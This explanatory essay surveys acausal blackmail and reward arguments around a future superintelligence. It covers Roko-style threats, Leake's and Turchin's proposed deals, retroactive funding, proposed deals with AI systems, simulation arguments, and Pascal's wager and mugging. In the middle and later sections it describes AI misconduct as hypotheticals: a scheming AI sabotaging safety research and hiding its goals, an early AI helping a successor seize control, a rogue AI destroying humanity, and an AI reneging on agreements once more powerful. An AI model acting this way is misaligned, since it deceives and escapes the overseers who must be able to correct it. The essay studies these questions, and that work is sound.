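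Much of this dispute concerns someone who has already received the blackmail letter. A potential contributor has only read an argument written by another human, and no system has contacted her, so she is in the position of someone who might be blackmailed later. At that stage, followers of CDT and FDT can agree that it is good to be a person who refuses, provided the threatener can tell that she would.

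### Acausal normalcy

The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks people pay too much attention to deals with one particular threatening system. He expects that if agents across a large universe reason about each other, norms that many of them can accept will matter more than such deals. He calls this idea acausal normalcy. An agent can gain more by doing what a large population approves of than by bargaining separately with each member. The population can also refuse to deal with agents who break its norms. Critch thinks many of these norms would be about respecting boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home. Torturing people for failing to donate would presumably violate such norms.

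Agents could arrive at such norms by proof, without simulating each other, much as two FairBots arrive at cooperation. Critch relies on a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that the agents support a norm, with □ standing for provability as before. Suppose the agents will support the norm if they can prove that a proof of their support would be enough to secure it. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. Then:

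1. If x is true, it follows from anything, so x implies (□x → x).
2. A proof of x therefore gives you a proof of (□x → x), so □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By the assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Combining this with step 2, □x implies x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of (□x → x), so □(□x → x) is true.
5. By the assumption again, x is true.

The lemma applies to any norm. If a group of superintelligences met the assumption for a norm of punishing non-contributors, the same five steps would establish that norm. The hope that the norms will be kind depends on Critch's judgement of what many different agents would accept. He also warns that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover these norms or obey them.

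Even if acausal normalcy holds, its norms may not protect humans. One LessWrong user suggested that superintelligences might agree to protect each other and feel no more obligation to us than we feel to the microbes we kill with soap. Humans also can't check what a distant system does or retaliate against it. One reply is that a powerful agent never knows whether a more powerful one exists, so it has some reason to support norms that protect the weak. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident that no stronger agent exists. Nobody has observed the agents these norms would govern, so acausal normalcy is at best a reason to expect extortion to be less common.

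### Whether the threat works is up to you

LessWrong users sometimes tell frightened readers that there is no objective answer to whether acausal extortion works, because each person chooses whether to respond to it. The argument behind this advice is that a threat is worth making only if its target would respond, so by deciding whether you would respond, you decide whether you are worth threatening.

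The argument is good against a selective threatener, such as the one in mechanical blackmail, as long as you can keep to your decision. But it fails if a system threatens a whole crowd because one person in ten gives in. Your refusal then deprives the system of one contribution and leaves you among the people it punishes. Whether refusing protects you therefore also depends on how well the system distinguishes you from everyone else, which you can't choose.

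If the system lacks that ability, the policy of refusing is only advice, but there is a more ordinary reason to follow it. Someone who pays whenever she hears a sufficiently frightening story about the future is likely to hear more of them from people alive today who can see that she pays.

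## Promised rewards for early contributors

The friendly form of the argument promises that if you help now, an aligned system (one with the goals its makers intended) or its makers will repay you after they succeed. A policy of refusing threats doesn't answer this form, because someone who never gives in to threats can still accept a good offer. You also no longer have to believe that a benevolent system would torture people, though you still need a reason to think that anybody would reward help they have already received.

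### Leake's claim about grateful winners

Tamsin Leake, who writes about AI alignment, gave such a reason in a LessWrong exchange about whether money will matter once AI can do all the work. The other person thought it critical to enter that period with wealth or wealthy friends, since nobody could save up by working then. Leake thought people should spend the money beforehand on making the transition go well.

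Leake argues that whoever solves alignment will have needed time to do it, so people who slow AI progress now are helping the eventual winner. If the winner follows a logical decision theory, Leake expects them to repay these helpers by giving the helpers' wishes some weight in the goals of the system that shapes the future, even if the winner couldn't tell at the time who was helping. People who reliably repay help succeed more often, so Leake groups repayment with taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

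A critic replied that agents following these theories behave like the program PrudentBot, and would reward you only if you would have refused to help someone who wasn't going to reward you. You can't make your help conditional in this way if you can't find out who will reward it. Leake answered that you need only some confidence that some winner will reward you, and named Yudkowsky as someone who would do so even if he didn't value reciprocity. The critic agreed that people might reward their helpers, but thought they would do it because they value reciprocity.

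Leake is right that a helper who sees a 10 per cent chance that the winner will reward helpers and nobody else can count that as an expected gain, whatever the winner's motive. But this doesn't explain why a winner who doesn't value reciprocity would reward them. Slowing AI progress gives every careful developer more time, including those who will never reward anyone, so it is hard to see how a winner's willingness to reward helpers could have attracted this kind of help.

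Leake's version has one advantage over Roko's, because the payers are human and may be alive today. You can learn whether a person usually keeps her word, and she can make you a promise before you help. But to the extent that you rely on her promise or reputation, you have an ordinary causal reason to expect payment.

The reward also conflicts somewhat with the goal that Leake expects the winner to choose. Leake thinks the makers are unlikely to divide the future according to people's present wealth and more likely to aim for something like coherent extrapolated volition. That goal includes no specific reward for helpers either, so they would receive something extra only if humanity, on reflection, wanted to thank them, or if the makers added a separate instruction.

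### Soares on when these agents cooperate

Soares argues against the impression that agents following logical decision theories are friendly to each other. In one of his examples, somebody puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another without predicting the agent's choice, then lets her take either or both. She takes both, because the contents don't depend on her choice. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, she defects. She would cooperate only if she expected to meet enough other opponents who would treat her according to how she had treated the rock.

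Soares's main example is a paperclipper, an AI that wants only to turn matter into paperclips. You have one locked in a box and are considering releasing it in return for half the universe. You study its code, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50 per cent. That gives you a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is more than you expect from the next AI somebody builds, so you let it out. Soares thinks you would get nothing, because a paperclipper that planned to cheat would have looked the same to you. You would have released it too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips by cheating.

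Showing that people are somewhat more likely to release trustworthy systems than untrustworthy ones wouldn't help much. For Soares, the question is whether your decision depended on what this particular system's code would later do, with that code held fixed. Even a good partial understanding of the code might not be enough, because the system could include an obscure component that works like a password and keep its bargains only with people who can find it.

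This weakens the argument that a system might as well give a very small reward. Soares considers a reward of one star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Giving it would make sense if the probability that your decision had depended on the system's were higher than about 10⁻²⁴. He thinks a superintelligence could examine how you decided and conclude that the probability was even lower. That much confidence takes as much evidence as correctly predicting about 80 coin tosses in a row. His view is only a guess about what a superintelligence could infer, but the inference would be easy to make about contributors who never examined any code.

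Soares thinks anyone who understood the paperclipper well enough to make the bargain work could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain. An aligned AI would presumably want to give people good lives anyway, so the friendly argument needs some reason to expect it to give contributors more than everyone else.

### Fairness and the incentive to take control

One objection on LessWrong to rewards for contributors is that a system friendly to all humanity might divide its efforts equally instead of wasting resources on rewarding some people. Even a system that favoured contributors might not favour them by much. Suppose it gives contributors $11 million and everyone else $10 million. To be worth making, a $1,000 gift then has to raise your chance of the extra $1 million by more than 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the whole $10 million depended on contributing. The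 threshold would actually be higher, because an extra million matters less to someone who already has ten.

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has discussed what a fair division might look like. His first answer is to ask the aligned superintelligence, but he thinks the question matters now because the division people expect affects what they do beforehand. He compares four options.

| How to divide future resources | What people would do now if they expected it | Hubinger's worry |
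|---|---|---|
| In proportion to present control of resources, including AI | Try to control AI, at the expense of aligning it | The owners may use their share badly |
| Equally among people alive now | Spread their ideals and create more people who share them | The present generation would rule over later ones |
| In whatever way does the most good | Nothing in particular | People alive now may not agree to it |
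| In proportion to the good each person did beforehand | Try to do good | Past benefactors may not go on doing good |

Hubinger prefers some combination of the last two. He would consider a division based purely on past merit a failure, but he still suggests that people who care about their own future resources should plan for that option rather than the first two. This gives the friendly argument some support, but the reward would be for doing good, which may not be the same as helping to create a particular system. A donor who had sped up a dangerous project could receive less than someone who had done nothing.

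Rewarding merit could also encourage recklessness. A commenter imagines a choice between two plans. The first gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving the world, and the second gives somebody else a 15 per cent chance. If the chosen plan fails, everyone dies. If you care only about your own share, you will choose the first plan whenever saving the world yourself would get you more than one and a half times what you would get if somebody else saved it. You face no penalty for failing, since nobody would be left to impose one.

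Another participant suggested giving everybody one unit of influence and taking some away from people who endanger the world. If your actions destroyed two-thirds of possible timelines, you would keep a third of a unit. Nobody could go below zero, so the system would never have to torture anyone.

The commenter replied that this wouldn't catch the gambler. Suppose you think a plan has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone in 99 per cent of timelines, and a 20 per cent chance of saving the world in 99 per cent of them. Among the timelines where people survive, the plan was the safe kind in 0.198 ÷ (0.198 + 0.008), or about 96 per cent. The survivors would usually conclude that you had endangered almost nobody. To avoid this, they would have to judge you by what you had good reason to expect when you acted.

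The commenter also considered a low cap on rewards, so that a person who saved the world would get about as much as anyone else in the most helpful 1 per cent. The cap would make reckless plans less tempting but also limit the very large payoff that a contributor needs to make up for a very small chance.

Hubinger says he often sees people reason along the lines of the first option, in which controlling AI today gives them resources later. If so, expected rewards may already be influencing people, but in a way he thinks is bad for safety. This influence doesn't require acausal trade, because these people expect to own the AI.

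### Turchin's written deal

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, tried to put an acausal deal in writing, in a text that he hopes any future system will read early in its development. He starts from the observation that Roko's argument places an obligation on the system as well as on people, because nobody would respond to a threat without expecting the system to carry it out. Turchin wants to use that obligation to people's advantage. He calls his version "AI Elf", and it has three parties:

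- The system preserves human lives and civilisation, prevents suffering and respects people's wishes, spending at least a thousandth of its resources on this whatever its final goal, as payment for its existence.
- People build the system as soon as possible, reasonably safely, without constraints that would damage its later development and without goals that conflict with its side of the deal.
- Remote observers, such as later versions of the system, aliens or the owners of a simulation, treat its conduct towards people as evidence of whether they can trust it.

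Turchin considered a personal reward for helpers but chose a universal one instead. He thought that if everyone got $1 million and helpers got $2 million, the difference would motivate people only weakly. If helpers got far more, the gap would in effect punish everyone else, and the deal would turn back into Roko's.

But a universal reward gives you almost no selfish reason to contribute, because you would receive it anyway. Suppose that your $1,000 gift raises the chance of such a system by 1 in 100 million and that its benevolence would be worth $10 million to you. Your expected gain is 10 cents. Someone who cares equally about eight billion people could count an expected gain of $800 million, if the system really would be benevolent. But she is giving for the ordinary altruistic reason that her gift might help cause a good outcome.

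The system also has little reason to deliver the promised rewards. Turchin writes that without a deal people would ban the research and build no AI, but companies are building AI for profit without waiting to find out whether a future system would accept his terms. A system that reads the message can see that people would have built it anyway. Leake's helpers were supposed to slow AI progress, whereas Turchin's side of the bargain is to build a superintelligence quickly.

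That leaves the remote observers to enforce the deal, and nobody knows whether they exist or what they want. Turchin estimates that his message, or a more sophisticated one, has about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe AI safer. He also offers to repay an AI that doesn't kill him in paperclips, or whatever else serves its goals.

### Shares, prizes and retroactive funding

People who want to reward early help can usually do it by ordinary means, such as shares. A shareholder has a legal claim on the company, though its value depends on whether courts can still enforce it after the company has built a very powerful AI. *Law-Following AI 3* warns that AI agents willing to break the law would make it harder for anyone to make credible promises now about what they will do after such systems arrive. Even so, a shareholder knows who owes her money and can sell her claim if she begins to doubt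 it.

Prizes can reward contributors who don't own any part of an AI company. A sponsor can offer a sum for solving a specified alignment problem, deposit the money and appoint judges before anyone starts work. As in the acausal argument, researchers contribute first and receive payment later, but with a prize they can read the rules and check that the money is there.

When the value of work is hard to specify in advance, funders can pay afterwards for whatever turns out to have helped. The organisers of Impact Markets, a project now called GiveWiki, considered payments that would fall due if humanity survived another year, survived the arrival of human-level AI, or survived a year with it. They also considered linking several funders with different time horizons, so that contributors might not have to wait for the last funder to pay. They tried for about two years to set up something similar,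 but couldn't find any more funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

That failure shows how much retroactive funding depends on contributors' trust in a particular payer. The organisers could see that they had run out of funders, but a contributor who expects a reward from a future system may never find out if none is ever going to pay.

### Promises to AI systems

Since 2025 several writers have proposed the reverse kind of deal, in which people promise to compensate AI systems for behaving safely. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* lists some of the conditions these deals usually need. The AI can't already be strong enough to get what it wants by force, it has to believe the promise, and it has to think people could detect a breach. Its goals also have to take fairly few resources to satisfy.

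Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal with an AI that secretly has different goals from its developer but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

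An AI can't sue, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) proposes getting around this with contracts between the developer and people the AI trusts. Each person publicly recommends that the AI work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI complies. These people informally promise the AI that they will spend the money as it wishes, and they can go to court if the developer doesn't pay. The AI therefore has to trust the courts to protect people's rights, which courts routinely do, and trust a few individuals to keep their word.

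Commenters on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* objected that a developer could show the AI a fake contract, since developers control much of what an AI sees. They also worried that prominent researchers who felt indebted to an AI might be easier for it to manipulate. One commenter thought nobody should pay until people could reliably detect and stop a rogue system. Nardo accepted that faked contracts were a serious problem and had come to think that most of a commitment's credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises.

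Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* deals with faked offers. Developers routinely test AI models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. Under the draft policy, a developer would promise not to deceive a model in statements that carry special markers, with a few stated exceptions. It would stop outsiders from using the markers, log each use and publish quarterly compliance reports. It would also say that it intends to compensate models harmed by helping the developer, and would save their weights (the numbers that make up a model) so that it could compensate them later. The draft doesn't firmly commit the developer to compensation, because nobody has worked out the details yet.

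Flora (2026), in *Cos'è il "benessere dei modelli" e perché Anthropic vieta di maltrattare Claude*, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of models it retires and to interviewing the models about their preferences before retiring them. This is a much smaller promise than payment, but outsiders can watch whether the company keeps it.

The arrangements differ in who makes the promise and who can enforce it.

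| Arrangement | Who makes the promise | Who enforces it | What the acausal version lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | The company | Courts | A legal claim that you can hold or sell |
| Prize | The sponsor | Courts, with judges to decide who has won | Published rules and a deposit |
| Retroactive funding | A later funder | Courts if there is a contract, otherwise concern for reputation | A payer whose record and funds you can check |
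| Redwood Research's deal | The developer and the foundation's trustees | Courts, as far as the law allows | Money set aside in advance |
| Nardo's contracts | The developer and the people the AI trusts | Courts for the developer's part, and nobody for the informal promises | Someone who can sue |
| Forethought's policy | The developer | A compliance officer who reports publicly | A way to recognise a sincere offer |

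None of these promises is completely secure, especially if the balance of power changes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models agreements between people and an AI that gradually stops depending on them. As the AI becomes more independent, it loses less by giving people less, so they can't assume it will honour terms it accepted while it was weaker. In the model, people can still halt the transition after the first period. An early contributor to a future system can't, because she has already made her whole contribution by the time the system could withhold her reward.

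Redwood Research lists acausal trade as one possible reason for people to keep their promises to AI systems. It also looks to more visible grounds for credibility, such as a record of paying, money in an endowment and legal arrangements for transferring it. A developer can offer more to make up for an AI's doubts, but a very large offer may itself be hard to believe.

An early AI that turned down such a deal might instead help a more powerful successor take over and hope for a reward afterwards. This would put it in much the same position as a human who contributes to a future system. Redwood Research thinks this would usually be a worse option than dealing with people, who already exist and can agree terms beforehand. It compares the AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will reward them, and notes that this has sometimes gone badly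 for the traitor.

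## Versions of the argument that rely on simulations

Some versions of the argument don't require the contributor to believe in acausal dependence. They suppose that the future system simulates people deciding whether to contribute, and that the simulated people can't tell they are in a simulation. You may be one of them. If so, the system already exists and can see what you decide, and your decision causes what it does to you next. This gives even a CDT agent a possible reason to contribute.

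The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* asks whether you should do everything you can to bring about simulated people who will face this same question and suffer a horrible fate if they answer no. If you answer no, you may turn out to be one of those people, created by somebody who answered yes. The post assumes that a computer program can have experiences like yours.

A commenter objected to the words "everything you can". A sensible person would ask how much to take away from her other goals, and the answer could well be nothing, depending on the cost of contributing and the size and likelihood of the penalty. Suppose contributing costs you $1,000 and only people in simulations face the penalty. If your credence (degree of belief) that you are in such a simulation is 1 in 1,000, contributing is worthwhile if the penalty is worse than losing $1 million. If your credence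 is 1 in a million, the penalty has to be worse than losing $1 billion.

### How likely you are to be in a simulation

Suppose the system exists with probability p and, if it exists, runs N simulations of you that feel exactly like your real life. Your credence that you are in one of them depends on how you reason about your own location.

The self-sampling assumption, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tells you to reason as if somebody had picked you at random from a group of observers who actually exist. Take the group to be everyone whose experiences match yours. The probability that the system exists stays at p. If it does exist, N of the N + 1 people in the group are simulations, so your credence is

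p × N/(N + 1)

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more people in your position. You therefore multiply the probability of each world by the number of such people in it. The world with the system gets a weight of p × (N + 1), of which pN belongs to the simulations. The world without it gets 1 − p. The two weights add up to pN + 1, so your credence is

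pN/(pN + 1)

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Simulations of you | Self-sampling | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | About 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | About 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 billion | About 1 in a million | 99.9 per cent |

Under the self-sampling assumption, your credence that you are simulated never rises above p, the probability that the simulations are run. Under the self-indication assumption, a large enough number of simulations, N, can bring that credence close to 1 for any p above zero, so anyone who describes a system that runs a billion copies of you can make you almost certain that you are one of the copies. The value of p should probably fall as N grows, since a billion simulations take more resources than a thousand, but it is hard to say by how much. Philosophers haven't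 agreed on which assumption is right.

The LessWrong post applies self-sampling to a much wider group, all observers. It supposes that only one person in 10,000 thinks about its question in the ordinary world, whereas nearly everybody does in a universe full of these simulations. Your thinking about the question is then 10,000 to 1 evidence for the simulations, which raises a prior probability of one in a million to about 1 in 100. So the self-sampling answer also depends on whom you compare yourself with.

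The post's author admits that any theory on which most observers share your thoughts would get the same boost. In the discussion that followed, the author began to doubt the calculation for another reason: exactly one observer is you personally, with or without the simulations, so the number of simulations may not be evidence of anything.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Both formulas assume that, if the system exists, you are equally likely to be any of the N + 1 people. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends this assumption. In its thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base when he gets a message from senders who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him, with exactly his experiences, in a replica of the base, and they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be equally confident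 that he is Dr. Evil and that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

To show this, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Al knew beforehand that somebody with his memories would wake up in either case. He therefore learns nothing about the coin by waking up, and his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent.

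Now suppose that both of them wake up whatever the coin shows, and let a be Al's credence that he is Al. If he then learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he would know just what he knew in the first case. So

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

which gives a = 1/2.

The disputed claim is that Al learns nothing about the coin by waking up. Someone who trusts his memory of being Al will treat waking up as evidence of how the coin landed. Elga replies that the duplicate would have the same memory, so the memory can't settle which of them he is. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which person you are is different from knowing that the chances are equal.

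Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to spread your credence evenly over different possible worlds, because you would then have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. His argument therefore supports the N/(N + 1) but does not determine p. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists because reliable people have told him so, but nobody has told a contributor that they have a duplicate.

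### Why a system would run the simulations

A simulated donor's money exists only inside the simulation, so a system that simulates her uses up resources without making its own creation more likely. The system could gain only if real people had contributed earlier because they feared they were simulations, and if their fear had depended on what the system would really do. This means that the system's reasoning still requires acausal dependence, even though the contributor's doesn't in this version, so the system may still have no reason to deliver the penalty.

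The LessWrong post suggests a causal motive: the simulator may suspect that it is in a simulation too, and that whoever is running it will punish it unless it runs simulations of its own. A commenter replied that a simulator with this fear would focus on pleasing its own simulator, who probably doesn't care about people who died long ago. The threat could reach you only through a chain of simulators, each punishing the next for failing to punish somebody.

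Another commenter thought people's psychology keeps them from responding to acausal blackmail at all, which would leave a simulator with even less to gain. The same commenter had met two people who independently hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely.

The simulation version also appeals only to self-interest. A donor who just wants AI to go well can ignore it. Her gift does good only if she is in the real world, so she should decide as if she were.

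Simulators with other aims are possible too, including some who would punish contributors. Elga noticed a similar difficulty. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains that share his experiences and face torture if they surrender. His enemies could answer with thousands, and he with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

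### Copies and personal identity

Roko imagined that the system might torture a simulated copy of the donor. The donor could reply that the copy's suffering wouldn't be hers. A copy made long after her death is someone else if being the same person requires the same living body, though it has a better claim to be her if continuity of memory and character is enough. But a thousand copies can't all be her, because they aren't the same person as each other. She might still care about them, as she might about anyone in pain, but then the system could just as well threaten to torture strangers.

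This reply is weaker against the simulation version, where the person who may suffer is the one making the decision now. If you are a copy, you will feel the pain, even if the original is a different person. Once the message arrives, Dr. Evil can no longer dismiss a duplicate's troubles as no concern of his, because he can't be sure that he isn't the duplicate.

The simulation does have to match your experiences, though. A system that had only a donor's emails and bank records would have to invent most of her memories, and the result would be a different person with different experiences. You could be such an invented person, with no original. Elga's principle can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because no real person would share your experiences.

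### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson reversed the idea on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, by proposing that people use simulations to influence a hostile system. In his example, a rogue AI appears in 2040 whose only goal is to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

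Nelson proposes making a public promise now. If people build a friendly AI rather than a rogue one, they will later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it has to decide whether to destroy humanity. They will switch the copy off if it goes ahead, and let it finish its calculation if it reforms. A real rogue AI that has read the promise can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

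Suppose the rogue AI would have a 99 per cent chance of finishing if it destroyed humanity in the real world, and a 95 per cent chance if it didn't. The copy will certainly finish if it reforms and certainly fail if it doesn't. The AI should then spare humanity if its credence that it is the copy is above 0.04/1.04, or just under 4 per cent.

Only people who have succeeded in building a friendly AI can carry out this promise. This is an extra reason to support an aligned project, because a better chance of success makes the promise more believable to a rogue AI in the worlds where the project fails. Making the promise requires almost nothing today. Nelson later proposed an "Open Promise" to ask a friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then keep it. He thought this would be worthwhile if it took a hundred-thousandth of people's resources and cut the chance of humanity's destruction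 from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent.

The main objection is that Nelson is making a threat, and a rogue AI might have a policy of not giving in to threats. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a post on Nelson's blog, includes this in a long list of ways the plan could fail. It also mentions a "credibility gap", because people who had safely built a friendly AI might no longer bother with the simulations. Finally, it says that humans never change their actions because of simulation arguments, so powerful AI systems may not either. If humans do ignore these arguments, that also counts against the version aimed at donors.

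### Matolcsi's plan to pay for restraint

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes rewarding the AI instead of threatening it. In this scenario, humanity solves alignment and its successors come to control a large part of the universe. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. The successors give the AI 10 real planets if it binds itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and does so before it is clever enough to check whether its world is real. If it harms people or starts testing for a simulation, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

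By sparing Earth, an AI that wants only paperclips gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if it is in a simulation. It should therefore spare Earth if it puts the chance that it is in a simulation above 1 in 11. The AI could lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year's delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi thinks the successors could compensate the AI for that as well.

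What the successors would have to offer the AI again depends on which of the two assumptions it makes. Suppose humanity had a 5 per cent chance of solving alignment and its successors would run 1,000 simulations. With self-indication, the AI's credence that it is in a simulation is 50/50.95, or about 98 per cent. With self-sampling among AIs that share its experiences, its credence is 5 per cent however many simulations there are, and the successors would have to offer more than 19 planets. Soares argued in the comments that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an updateless AI that maximises expected utility, but thought the first AI to take over might well use something like CDT.

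Matolcsi's plan, like Nelson's, needs somebody to succeed at alignment, so it also gives you a reason to support an aligned project, though this adds very little to the ordinary reason. A $1,000 gift that raised the chance of success by 1 in 100 million would barely change an AI's credence, and the successors could compensate by offering slightly more. The plan might even make giving seem less urgent, since it gives people some hope of surviving a failure. Matolcsi warns against complacency, because humanity would still lose the rest of the universe and a takeover could kill a great many people.

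The most serious objection came from Wei Dai, who argued that nothing people do today can bind their successors. He compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. But he also worried that his future self, safe after a million years, would no longer think it worth giving up 10 planets to save one. The humans would then gain nothing further by giving up the planets, like the future system in the original argument.

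Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to help. If success had required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, there would be so many failed worlds for each successful one that the survivors could hardly offer one star per failed world. Matolcsi thinks the chance of success is much higher, and that civilisations roughly like ours could contribute too. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self, much as Dr. Evil could install more brains. Matolcsi replied that the AI would also have to offer more than people who are willing to give up several planets to save one, and an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't do that.

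Turchin similarly claims in his message to future AI systems that the reader is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, perhaps with other simulations above that one. Matolcsi thinks humans are probably in a simulation too, although he counts his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in the kind he proposes, since he would prefer to fill it with actors or unconscious people. He concludes that this shouldn't really change what anyone does. An AI about to take over can guess that simulators descended from humans would want it to spare humans. People have no comparable guess about what their own simulators want, and the simulators in Matolcsi's proposal would be testing the AI rather than the people who funded the AI.

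## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

Roko gave odds of 1 in 500. At those odds, his argument would hardly need Pascal-style reasoning, because people insure themselves against smaller risks. The real chance is probably far lower, but under premise 4 a large enough reward or penalty makes up for this.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument of this kind in notes that appeared in print in 1670, after his death. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked which way it was better to bet. Wagering for God meant living in a way that encourages belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the payoffs as follows, where f1, f2 and f3 are any finite amounts:

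| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected utilities are

- wagering for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞
- wagering against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3, which is finite

An infinite reward has infinite expected value at any probability p above zero, whether p is one half or one in a trillion. A strict atheist can avoid the wager's conclusion by setting p at exactly zero. It is harder to assign zero probability to a future system that gives endless rewards, because nothing in its description is contradictory.

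### The mixed-strategy objection

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if you grant all his premises. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if you wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even if you have a beer instead, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God one day, and that chance times infinity is also infinite. Every act therefore has the same expected utility, so the argument gives you no reason to prefer any of them.

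An infinite reward from a future system leads to the same result. Someone who throws away a fundraising letter might still change her mind and donate next year, so throwing it away also has infinite expected value.

One reply is to break the tie by choosing the act that makes the infinite reward most likely. That rule is sensible, but Pascal's argument doesn't include it. The philosopher Bradley Monton replied that if the coin lands tails, you have the same reason to toss it again, and if you keep tossing, you are certain to get heads eventually. But this doesn't work for every chance device. Suppose you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wager for God only if a die lands on 1. The chance that you never wager for God is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half.

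Hájek offers four repaired versions of the wager. One uses surreal numbers, a number system in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth less than wagering outright. But adding one to an infinite surreal number also makes it larger, whereas Pascal held that nothing could be better than salvation. Someone who promises endless rewards from a machine needn't share that belief, so a repaired version may suit her better than it suits Pascal.

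Without such a repair, the problem also affects people who reject the wager. If you allow a one-in-a-million chance that Pascal was right about your situation, a millionth of infinity is still infinity, so all your options again have the same expected utility. If you also allow some chance of an infinite loss, the expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge". Hájek takes the result as a reason not to put infinite utilities into decision theory in this simple way.

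Leben's *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies Pascal's reasoning to AI and has the same arithmetic problem. It treats human extinction as an infinite loss and considers only dangers that pass some threshold of plausibility. Advanced AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out for lack of it. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, so the finite benefits of AI decide the matter in its favour. But minus infinity plus any finite benefit is still minus infinity, so both choices have the same expected value regardless of the benefits.

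### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* describes a similar problem with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

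Under one formal version of Occam's razor, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. The rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about 1 in a million, and one that takes 332 bits starts at about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which may be low enough to offset a threat against 10¹⁰⁰ people. But a short program can also compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the rule makes a threat against that many people only slightly less probable than one against far fewer.

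*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return with ten times its contents. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do so is perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal lowers his estimate, because he doubts that the man has so much money.

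The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He gets Pascal to admit a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain in happy days is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

so he hands over the wallet.

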